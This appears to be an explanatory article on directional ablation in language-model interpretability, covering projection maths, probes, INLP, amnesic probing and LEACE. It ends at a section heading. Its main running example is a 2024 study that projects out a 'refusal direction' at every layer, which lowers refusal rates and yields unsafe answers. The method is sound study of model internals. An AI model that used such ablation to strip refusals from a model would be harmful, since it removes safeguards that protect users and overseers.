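# Testing whether a model needs a representation direction by projecting it out

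## What is tested when a direction is projected out?

Directional ablation, or projecting out a direction, is an experiment on a neural network's internal state. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, look for a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that tracks some behaviour, such as refusing a request. They then delete the pattern while the model runs and compare the behaviour with and without the deletion. If the model stops refusing, they usually conclude that it needed the pattern to refuse, and if it refuses as before, that it did not.

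The deletion is one line of algebra that nobody disputes. Both conclusions are harder to defend than they look, for reasons that depend on where the pattern sits in the model and exactly what the algebra removes.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each vector can have from a few hundred entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every token that could come next.

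A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. For a single token, in roughly the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer ℓ does this:

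h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

MLP_ℓ is the output of a small network that handles each token separately. Attn_ℓ is the output of attention, which moves information from one token's stream to another's. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

An activation here is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 1,600 activations, so anyone projecting out a direction has to choose which layers and positions to change.

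Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there until another layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weight matrices to match would leave its behaviour unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect any single entry of the vector to represent a concept. Researchers look for a direction, which is a unit vector v, usually with every entry nonzero, such that the activation's component along v rises and falls with the concept. It is a hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues list considerable evidence for it and many counterexamples, and regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

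### How researchers fit a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and ran 13 chat models on them. At each layer, and at each token of the fixed template text that follows the instruction, they averaged the activations over the harmful set (μ) and over the harmless set (ν) and subtracted:

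r = μ − ν

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector. This procedure yields one candidate for each combination of layer and position. The selected candidate was the one that, on separate validation prompts, best switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, with little other change.

The alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activation h. A linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive. Training, commonly by logistic regression, sets the weights w. Scaling w to length one also gives a direction.

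The difference of means and a probe can give different directions, even on perfect data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, and a two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates the reason. Suppose a true statement adds +1 along (1, 0) and a false one adds −1. Suppose an unrelated feature also adds an amount f along (0.6, 0.8), and f varies in the same way among true and false statements. Averaging cancels f, so the difference of means points along (1, 0), the truth direction. A probe is trained to separate the two groups, and the direction that separates them best is (0.8, −0.6), because it is at right angles to f's direction and so unaffected by f. That probe makes no mistakes, but it points about 37 degrees away from the truth direction. Projecting out (1, 0) would remove all of truth's contribution, while projecting out the probe's direction would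 leave part of it.

In the LLaMA-2 models that Marks and Tegmark studied, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but the difference-of-means directions influenced the models' outputs more. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor reason for choosing one direction over another to delete. The toolkit paper *MURANO* (2026) has since tried to reproduce some of their results on LLaMA-2-13B. Its difference-of-means intervention came within 0.03 of the original figures, though some probe accuracies differed by as much as 10.5 percentage points.

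### Subtracting the component

Take an activation h and a unit vector v. The dot product h·v gives the distance that h extends along v, so (h·v)v is the part of h that lies along v, and whatever remains is at right angles to v. Deleting the direction means keeping only the remainder:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The projected vector h' has no component along v, because h'·v = h·v − (h·v)(v·v), which is zero when v is a unit vector (v·v = 1). For a probe weight vector w that isn't unit length, the formula divides by the squared length of w: h' = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Of all the vectors with no component along v, h' is the nearest to h. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) give this as the reason for using a perpendicular projection in *Null It Out*, because it disables the probe while changing distances as little as possible.

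Now with numbers. Let h = (5, 0, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

- The component along v is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3.
- The part to subtract is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0).
- The new activation is h' = (3.2, −2.4, 2).
- As a check, 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0.

The second entry changed from 0 to −2.4 because the projection removes the component along v, not individual entries. A second activation, (8, 4, 2), comes from a prompt where the concept is stronger. Its component along v is 8, and the projection sends it to (3.2, −2.4, 2) as well. The two activations differed only along v, so later layers now receive the same activation at this spot for both prompts. An activation of (5, 0, 6) becomes (3.2, −2.4, 6). Its third entry is unchanged, and if that entry also rose and fell with the concept, later layers could still use it to detect the concept.

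A component of zero is also not necessarily neutral. The ordinary activations in this example had components of 3 and 8 along v, and if most prompts fall in that range, the later layers rarely or never receive a component of 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the projected vector is not guaranteed to land in a meaningful part of the space. One model tested there, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under the projection. If a behaviour disappears because the model is producing nonsense, the test doesn't show that this behaviour in particular depended on v.

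### The delta

Researchers run the same prompts through the intact model and through the ablated model, which has the direction projected out. The delta is the ablated result minus the intact result. If the intact model shows a behaviour in 40 of 100 prompts and the ablated model shows it in 30, the delta is 30 − 40 = −10 percentage points. Some papers would report the same outcome as a 25 per cent relative loss, since 10 is a quarter of 40, so comparing two results requires checking which unit each one uses.

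The behaviour can also be measured on a continuous scale. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt by the first token of the answer, using the margin between the model's scores for openers such as "Sorry" and its scores for openers such as "Sure". The delta is the shift in that margin. Unlike a refusal rate, the margin can show a weaker tendency to refuse in a model that still refuses every time. However, it may also shift a long way without any answer changing.

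### Readable, sufficient, necessary

Papers on directions tend to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

A property is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations. Testing this requires no intervention, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference clearly in BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information, which meant removing 36 directions rather than one, changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information, which a probe could read with 92 per cent accuracy, cut it to 62 per cent. When the researchers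 hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing the phrase information lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points for phrase beginnings and 1.5 for phrase endings. So BERT may make some use of the phrase information, but erasing it had a far smaller effect than erasing parts of speech, and the probe accuracies gave little hint of that difference.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar split inside a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many candidate features) to see what a truth probe was detecting. Deleting features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's sensitivity flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and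 deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the features on half the data and tested on the other half, shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only ones, but the gap was much smaller, at 12 per cent against 8.5.

Sufficiency is the claim that adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. To test this, Arditi and colleagues gave their models 100 harmless instructions while adding r to the activations at one layer. The models began refusing, and in one case declined to list the benefits of yoga. Necessity is the claim that the behaviour fails or weakens without the direction. To test this, they projected r out and gave the models 100 harmful instructions, most of which the intact models refused. Refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers. Based on these experiments, they call the direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

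Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Two light switches wired in parallel are each sufficient to turn on a lamp but not necessary, while two wired in series are each necessary but not sufficient. A steering experiment that produces a behaviour by adding a direction therefore does not show whether the model ordinarily relies on that direction.

Papers in this literature use "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely than logicians do. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. A drop from 40 prompts showing the behaviour to 30 does not meet that standard. They define a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, but adding a vector to a model leaves the rest of the model running. Most papers treat necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree, judged by how much the behaviour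 changes.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different types of refusal do not all have the same direction, but their directions share a large common component. The evidence for this component is that ablating a direction built from a mixture of 11 sets of refusal prompts suppressed refusal broadly. A finding that a model needs "the refusal direction" therefore applies to the specific vector tested, which depends on the prompts used to build it, and the name is a convenient simplification.

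### Two conclusions and one premise

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues erased directions learned by probes, where earlier work on word vectors had relied on hand-picked ones. Elazar and colleagues then tested what a model uses by erasing directions in this way, in a paper first released in 2020 and published in its final form in 2021. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) argued that one well-aimed projection could replace 35 successive ones. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied a single projection at every layer and token position.

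The reasoning has changed less than the technique. If a model uses a property for a task, Elazar and colleagues wrote, then removing the property should hurt performance, and if removing it does little, one can argue that the property is not a significant factor. Carried over to a single direction, this gives two inferences:

- The behaviour dropped, so the model needs it.
- Nothing changed, so the model does not need it.

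Projecting out v is guaranteed to remove the component along v from the activations where the projection acts, but not the information that people usually want to draw conclusions about, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that both inferences assume the ablation removed its target from the layer. Strictly, they must also assume that the information became unavailable to the rest of the model, because a later layer can write it again and attention can copy it from another token.

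Without the premise, a null result shows almost nothing, because the model may have used whatever the projection left behind. A drop in performance still shows that the model's later computation was sensitive to that component, provided the projection did no general damage. Jiang describes this as fragility to one coordinate and distinguishes it from necessity, which concerns whether the model could still do the task without access to the information. In the running example, a delta of −10 could come from a model that has lost the information and relies on cruder cues in the remaining 30 prompts, or equally from one that still has all the information but in a form its later layers can only partly use.

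## How is a direction removed at one layer, a band or every layer?

The projection formula changes a single activation, but an experiment applies it to many. In the earlier example of a 50-token prompt and 32 layers, removing a direction after one layer changes 50 activations, and removing it after every layer changes all 1,600. Researchers call both ablating the direction. To interpret the delta, a reader needs to know which layers and token positions the researchers changed, where inside each layer they did it, whether they removed the same vector every time, and what value they left in place of the removed component, since zero is only one option.

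### Choosing the layers

The projection runs after each layer in a set S, at each token position in a set P. Single-layer, band and all-layer ablation differ only in S.

```
h[t] ← starting vector of token t, for every position t
for layer = 1 to L:
    h ← the residual stream after this layer, computed from h
    if layer is in S:
        for every position t in P:
            h[t] ← h[t] − (h[t]·v) v
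compute the next-token scores from h

single-layer ablation:   S = {20}
band ablation:           S = {16, 17, ..., 24}
all-layer ablation:      S = {1, 2, ..., L}
```

In an invented four-layer model, a token's starting vector has a component of 1 along v, and the layers add 2, 3, 1 and 2 to that component. The table gives the component after each layer, assuming for simplicity that each layer adds the same amount even when its input has changed.

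| v removed after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no layer | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| layer 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| layers 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a real model, what each layer adds depends on its input, so the later numbers would usually shift. The projection guarantees zeros only at the chosen layers, so those would stay the same.

If v is projected out only after layer 2, layer 3 receives no component along v, but layer 4 does, because layer 3 has written along v again. Layer 2 also read the component before it was removed, and may have used it to write something else into the residual stream. A null result from removing the direction at one layer therefore shows, at most, that the model doesn't need the component at that point.

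The result can depend heavily on the layer chosen. Jiang trained a small Mamba model (a type of network that carries a running state forward instead of using attention) to track how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then fitted a probe for depth at each of the model's 24 layers and projected out that probe's direction, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 46 percentage points at layer 19, though the drop varied widely across four training runs. It fell by less than one point at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

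Band ablation stops a run of layers from passing on the component along v. It suits a behaviour that the model seems to compute over several layers, but layers after the band can still write along v.

All-layer tests usually follow the procedure that Arditi and colleagues used in 2024. Even with every layer in S, the pseudocode above leaves two gaps. Layer 1 still reads the component along v in the starting vector, and inside each layer the MLP can read whatever attention has just written along v. Arditi and colleagues closed both gaps by projecting out one fixed direction at the start of every layer and again between attention and the MLP, at every token position. This intervention lowered their models' refusal rates.

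They tested sufficiency much more locally, by adding the direction at only one layer. This difference is reasonable because an added vector stays in the stream for later layers to read, whereas a removed component can come back. But "necessary and sufficient" then combines results from two interventions of very different extent. A direction could pass both tests even if removing it only at the layer where it was added would have changed little.

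*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) later applied all-layer removal to requests that clash mildly with a model's trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B answered 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question instead of doing the task. Jalal-Kamali fitted a difference-of-means direction at layer 40 on half of the requests, then projected it out at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half. He chose every layer because later layers can write a component back if it is removed at only one. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the halves were swapped. Projecting out a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. Most of the behaviour therefore depended on the direction, but removing it at every layer doesn't show which layers mattered.

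Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, did the same for sentiment. Radwan averaged the activations on about 50 short texts for each of nine emotion categories, one of them neutral, and used the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Removing it at every layer and position lowered accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by less than a point on average in each model. The procedure was the same each time, so the differences must come from the models or from how well the fitted direction suited each one, but the accuracy drops alone don't show which.

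### Choosing the token positions

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token has its own residual stream. Researchers can project v out of the residual streams of the prompt tokens, the answer tokens, or both.

Removing v from the prompt alone still affects the whole answer, because attention at each new token reads from the altered prompt, but the layers can still write along v at the new positions. Removing v from the answer alone doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. It also can't change the first token of the answer, because the model computes that token from the stream of the last prompt token. If a model determines how it will respond by the end of the prompt, removal from the answer alone may show no effect even when v strongly influenced that decision.

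*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared removing a sentiment direction at every token with removing it only at commas. The researchers had Pythia-2.8b label film reviews as positive or negative, and kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, while removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model was evidently storing some of the sentiment of the preceding words there. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, barely more than the 18 from removing one direction, so little else at the commas seems to have mattered for this task.

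They conclude from the accuracies that nearly half of the direction's effect came from the commas (18 of the 38 points of accuracy lost). The margin between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" gives a smaller share, about a quarter, since it shrank by 71 per cent with removal everywhere and by 18 per cent with removal at the commas. The estimated contribution of a set of positions therefore depends on how one measures the behaviour.

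A direction is also often removed at more positions than it was fitted on. Arditi and colleagues and Radwan each fitted their direction at one position at or near the end of the text, then removed it at every position. At earlier positions, the component along v may track something else, and removing it may contribute to the delta. Jiang reduced this risk by training one probe per layer on all the positions that had a label to predict, so that the direction suited the whole sequence.

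### One fixed direction or one per layer

A fixed direction v is a good choice if the concept stays on roughly the same line throughout the network. Suppose instead that at some layer the concept shifts activations by 10 units along a unit vector u whose cosine with v is 0.8. Projecting out v removes a component of length 8 and leaves one of length √(10² − 8²) = 6, which later layers can still use. Even with a cosine of 0.99, the remaining component has a length of about 1.4.

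Anyone using a fixed direction must also choose which layer to take it from. Jalal-Kamali took it from layer 40, in the middle of a long run of layers where a probe predicted the behaviour about equally well. In Qwen3-8B, Radwan ablated the direction from block 23, although the direction from block 31 gave the best sentiment scores in a separate comparison of layers.

The alternative is to fit a new direction v_ℓ at each layer ℓ. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for sets of directions in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They had found that some steering vectors changed how much risk four open models took in gambling tasks, while others changed the models' self-reported appetite for risk in questionnaires. To test whether the two kinds of effect depended on each other, they removed the directions for one kind and measured how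 much of the other remained. Directions in a set can overlap, so they first converted each layer's set into perpendicular unit vectors to avoid subtracting the overlap twice. The remaining vectors kept between 92 and 102 per cent of their effect.

Kocielnik and colleagues removed the set of directions in two ways. In one, they projected it out of the model's activations at every layer and position, which tests whether the computation depends on those directions. In the other, they projected it out of the steering vector before adding the vector to the residual stream, which leaves the model's own activations alone and tests only what the added vector contained. For example, vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risk kept only 32 per cent of their effect on the gambling tasks after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a general push towards larger quantities. This result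 describes the vectors and isn't evidence that the models normally need those cues to gamble.

Fitting a separate direction at each layer handles a concept whose direction changes between layers, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Projecting out one fixed v leaves no component along v in the output of any chosen layer. If the directions differ, removing v_12 after layer 12 can leave a component along v_13 in the stream, and layer 13 receives it before its own projection runs. Researchers also usually fit all the directions on the intact model, so the direction fitted at layer 13 may no longer be the right one once the ablation has changed that layer's input. In an 80-layer model, the delta reflects the loss of up to 80 different vectors, so it isn't directly comparable with the delta from removing one.

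### Removing to zero or to the average

The difference of means depends only on how two groups of prompts differ, but the projection also removes any component along v that the groups share.

Let v = (1, 0), and suppose that prompts with the concept produce the activation (11, 2) and prompts without it produce (9, 2). The concept accounts for a difference of 2 along v, on top of a large component that every prompt shares. Ordinary projection sends both activations to (0, 2). The alternative is to remove only the deviation from the average activation μ:

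h' = h − ((h − μ)·v)v

With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, μ = (10, 2). For the first activation, (h − μ)·v = 1, so h' = (10, 2). For the second, it is −1, and h' is again (10, 2). Both methods make the two prompts indistinguishable, but removal to zero moves the activations by 11 and 9 units, while removal to the average moves each by 1.

Normalisation then widens the gap. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before attention and the MLP read it. If this simply meant dividing by the vector's length, the second entry of (11, 2) would become 2/11.2, or about 0.18. It would be 0.20 after removal to the average and 1 after removal to zero. Removal to zero would therefore make the next layer receive an entry unrelated to the concept at more than five times its usual strength.

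Dang and Ngo (2026) report in *Centered Ablation* that last-layer activations in real models cluster far from the origin, which means they share a large component. If a direction overlaps with this shared component, setting activations to zero along that direction also changes them on ordinary inputs. Ablating whole parts of a model can have a related effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that setting an attention head's output to zero generally changed the size of the residual stream more than other kinds of ablation did, by around 5 per cent for one head in a last layer. For some heads, the different kinds of ablation had similar effects.

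The value a component is set to can determine the model's behaviour even when the component carries no information about the prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* describes a variant in which Arditi and colleagues projected out the difference-of-means vector and then added it back, and refusal returned. With or without the added vector, every prompt has the same component along the direction, and only that constant differs. The change in behaviour from setting the component to zero therefore combines the effect of losing information with the effect of the new constant.

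This affects how to read Radwan's largest result, in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a two-way task fell to 50.5 per cent, about chance. The model may have lost the information about sentiment. But if zero lies well to the negative side of the usual range, the model may instead have labelled nearly every sentence negative, which would produce about the same accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

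Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction differs from removing it, because subtracting the same amount from every prompt preserves the differences between prompts at that layer. In a separate experiment, Jalal-Kamali subtracted 12 units of the direction at layer 40, where a typical activation was about 12 units long. The model stopped asking clarifying questions entirely, which had not happened even when the direction was removed at all 80 layers. The experiment shows that a strong push against the direction suppresses the behaviour, but not whether the model needs the information along it.

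Replacing activations with their average can do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in image-recognition networks, ablating more and more feature maps (the outputs of individual image filters), and found that setting them to zero was significantly less damaging. One possible reason is that many filters in such networks are inactive for most images, so zero would be a normal value for them.

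The average also depends on which prompts are used to compute it. If μ comes only from prompts without the concept, the example above moves every activation to (9, 2), and later layers receive input resembling that from a prompt without the concept. With a balanced μ, the input is halfway between the two cases. An average can also preserve the information it is meant to remove. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes how this happens when prompts differ in length and the average is taken separately at each token position. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there is that prompt's own activation. In the formula above, h − μ would be zero and the removal would do nothing. To avoid this, the paper pools all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

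*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros to see whether the findings depend on the method. It also lists the option of substituting the value from a different prompt. For a single direction, that means projecting out v and adding back another prompt's component along v. The new value is one the model produces, but the result depends on which prompt supplied it.

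### Reading and writing the same tensor

Researchers read and change activations with hooks, short pieces of code that run when the model reaches a given point. The hook that collects activations for the probe and the hook that performs the ablation should act on the same tensor (the array that holds the activations). Otherwise the probe finds a direction in one tensor and the ablation removes it from another. This mistake raises no error, and the experiment still produces a delta.

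Jiang ran into the problem when comparing architectures. A Mamba block returns its own new output and the residual stream from before that output was added. The stream after the block is the sum of the two, so saving only the returned stream captures it one block too early. Jiang found that the resulting error was 0.31 times as long as the true stream in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 times as long at either end.

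A hook that removes a direction by changing a block's output must account for the earlier stream, which is added to that output. Suppose the earlier stream is (4, 1), the block's own output is (1, 2) and v = (1, 0). The stream after the block is (5, 3), and projecting out v should give (0, 3). Projecting v out of the block's output alone gives (0, 2), so the stream becomes (4, 3), which keeps most of the component along v. To get (0, 3), the hook has to change the block's output to (0, 3) − (4, 1) = (−4, 2). In Jiang's code, one module captures the stream after each block and, for an intervention, solves for the block output that produces the intended stream.

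GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, has a different problem. Its software can return a list of hidden states, which contains the stream before each block and one final entry. The software records that final entry after the model's last normalisation, although it looks like the stream directly after the last block. For the 12-layer Pythia-160M, a probe trained on this entry learns from normalised vectors, while an ablation at the last block changes the stream before normalisation. Jiang had to abandon one comparison at this layer because describing the result differently could not fix the mismatch.

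Rescaling the activations before training a probe creates a similar mismatch, even with both hooks in the right place. Many researchers standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ, so the probe's weights apply to the standardised vector. Dividing each weight by that entry's σ and scaling the result to length one gives the matching direction in the model's own activations. With weights of (0.8, 0.6) and standard deviations of 4 and 1, the division gives (0.2, 0.6), and the unit vector is about (0.32, 0.95). Projecting out (0.8, 0.6) instead would remove a direction about 35 degrees away from the one the probe uses.

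## Why does deleting one direction often leave the information readable?

Even when the probe and the ablation act on the same tensor, the ablation guarantees only that this probe stops working. A new probe trained on the ablated activations may recover the same information from other directions at the same layer.

### Two copies of one fact

Jiang gives a minimal example. Suppose a layer writes a yes-or-no fact y, equal to 1 or 0, into two coordinates, so that its activation is h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, 0), gives h' = (0, y). The old probe now receives 0 for every prompt, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without error.

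Whether the behaviour survives depends on what the later layers compute from h. Here are four possibilities for a prompt with y = 1:

| What the later layers check | Value before ablation | Value after ablation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate above 0.5 | 1 | 0 | fails |
| Second coordinate above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| Sum above 0.5 | 2 | 1 | unchanged |
| Sum above 1.5 | 2 | 1 | fails |

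The ablated activation still contains y in every row, so neither the failures nor the successes show whether the model could work without y. In the last row, the later layers receive the surviving copy of y, but their computation requires a total that only two copies together can reach.

To detect this, a researcher can run the refit check, which means training one new probe from scratch on the ablated activations, at the same layer and with the same settings as before. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information is still available after the ablation, and the researcher can't tell from the delta whether the model needs it.

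Exact copies alone would not make the ablation fail, though. The example assumes that the probe happened to use only the first coordinate. Ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would weight both coordinates equally, giving the direction (0.71, 0.71). Projecting that out sends (1, 1) to (0, 0), which removes both copies. Deleting one direction fails when the probe's direction differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

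The earlier truth example has this mismatch. Truth adds +1 or −1 along (1, 0), but the best probe points along (0.8, −0.6) because the unrelated feature f lies along (0.6, 0.8). Let f be 0.5 or −0.5, equally often for true and false statements. After projecting out the probe's direction, every activation lies on the line through (0.6, 0.8). True statements are at 1.1 or 0.1 on that line and false ones are at −0.1 or −1.1, so a new probe can classify every statement correctly by checking the sign.

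### Deleting directions until no probe works

An obvious remedy is to keep going. Ravfogel and colleagues called their version iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the projected activations, and project out its direction as well.
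4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Each classifier is trained only on what the earlier projections left, so its direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The sequence is therefore equivalent to a single projection that removes the subspace of all combinations of the collected directions. Each round removes one dimension for a property with two classes, and can remove one per class for a property with more.

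"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe, a set of word vectors, by trying to erase the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP and with 49.3 per cent accuracy after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered its accuracy to 54.4 per cent, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. But a small neural network trained on the vectors after all 35 rounds still recovered the gender association with 85 per cent accuracy. INLP is designed only to make linear classifiers fail, and the later layers of a language model are not linear, so they may still be able to use the information that remains.

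INLP can also remove too much. In the truth example, the second round removes (0.6, 0.8), and since the space has only two dimensions, every activation becomes (0, 0). This erases f as well as the truth value. A behaviour that depended only on f would fail, and the delta would make it look as if the behaviour depended on truth.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used this procedure to test BERT. For each of six grammatical or semantic properties, they ran INLP on the activations after BERT's last layer until a classifier's accuracy was within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

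"Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage comes from losing any dimensions. The second restores the property by attaching a short code for the correct label to each ablated activation and retraining the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the drop; otherwise, the erasure also removed something else that BERT was using.

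The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy on text where it could see the word it had to predict. The intact model scored about 94 per cent.

| Property erased | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal | With labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
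| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase endings | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing, because random removal did far less harm and giving the labels back repaired the damage. The result for grammatical relations is weak, because random removal did nearly as much damage as erasure. Both removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, accuracy fell to 4.67 per cent in both cases.

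The errors support the view that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words. With the word hidden, erasing this information cut accuracy from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In sample sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if it no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

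Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a probe read a property and how much erasing that property hurt the model's performance, but six properties are too few to rule one out.

### How many directions does linear erasure need?

Erasing 12 parts of speech mathematically requires removing far fewer than 264 directions. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a property is linearly unreadable exactly when every class has the same average activation. "Linearly unreadable" means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

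The proof relies on the loss being convex, which implies that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If all the class averages coincide, the classifier can do no better than one that gives every prompt the same output. If the averages differ, giving the classifier a small weight along the difference lowers its loss.

A linear erasure therefore only has to remove the differences between class averages. These span one direction for two classes, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes, and at most k − 1 directions for k classes. So the number of INLP rounds doesn't measure how many copies of the information a layer holds. Each round removes the direction that best separates the classes, which may be far from the direction of the difference between their averages, so some of that difference can remain after many rounds.

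If a property has two classes, projecting out the difference between the class means makes it linearly unreadable at the layer and on the data used to compute those means. Directions taken from trained probes lack this guarantee. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* replaced 35 rounds of INLP by projecting out the mean difference once, which also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did.

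Among all the linear edits that equalise the class averages, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes the activations least. For two classes its formula reduces to

h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

where μ is the overall average activation, d is the difference between the class averages, and w is the direction of a least-squares probe, computed as Σ⁻¹d from the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. The formula uses the probe to measure how much of the concept is present, and then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. Ordinary projection uses the same direction for both jobs.

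In the truth example, d points along (1, 0), w points along (0.8, −0.6) and μ is zero. The table compares the methods on a true statement and a false statement, both with f = 0.5.

| Method | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | (1.3, 0.4) | (−0.7, 0.4) |
| Project out the probe's direction | (0.66, 0.88) | (−0.06, −0.08) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Project out the difference of means | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
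| LEACE | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |

The unrelated feature f contributed (0.3, 0.4), and only LEACE preserves that contribution exactly. Projecting out the difference of means erases the truth information equally well, but it also removes part of f's contribution because f's direction overlaps with the truth direction.

Belrose and colleagues used two methods to try to erase information about 18 parts of speech from single layers of BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, yet a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The methods also gave different results about where the information mattered most, with the largest effect at layer 11 for LEACE and layer 6 for INLP.

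Two erasures can have the same guarantee but change the model's prediction loss by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, fitting each layer's erasure on activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that makes the classes equally unreadable but doesn't account for correlations between features. Guessing from word frequencies alone would give 2.90. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so this control could not have revealed the extra damage from the older method.

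### What the linear guarantee leaves out

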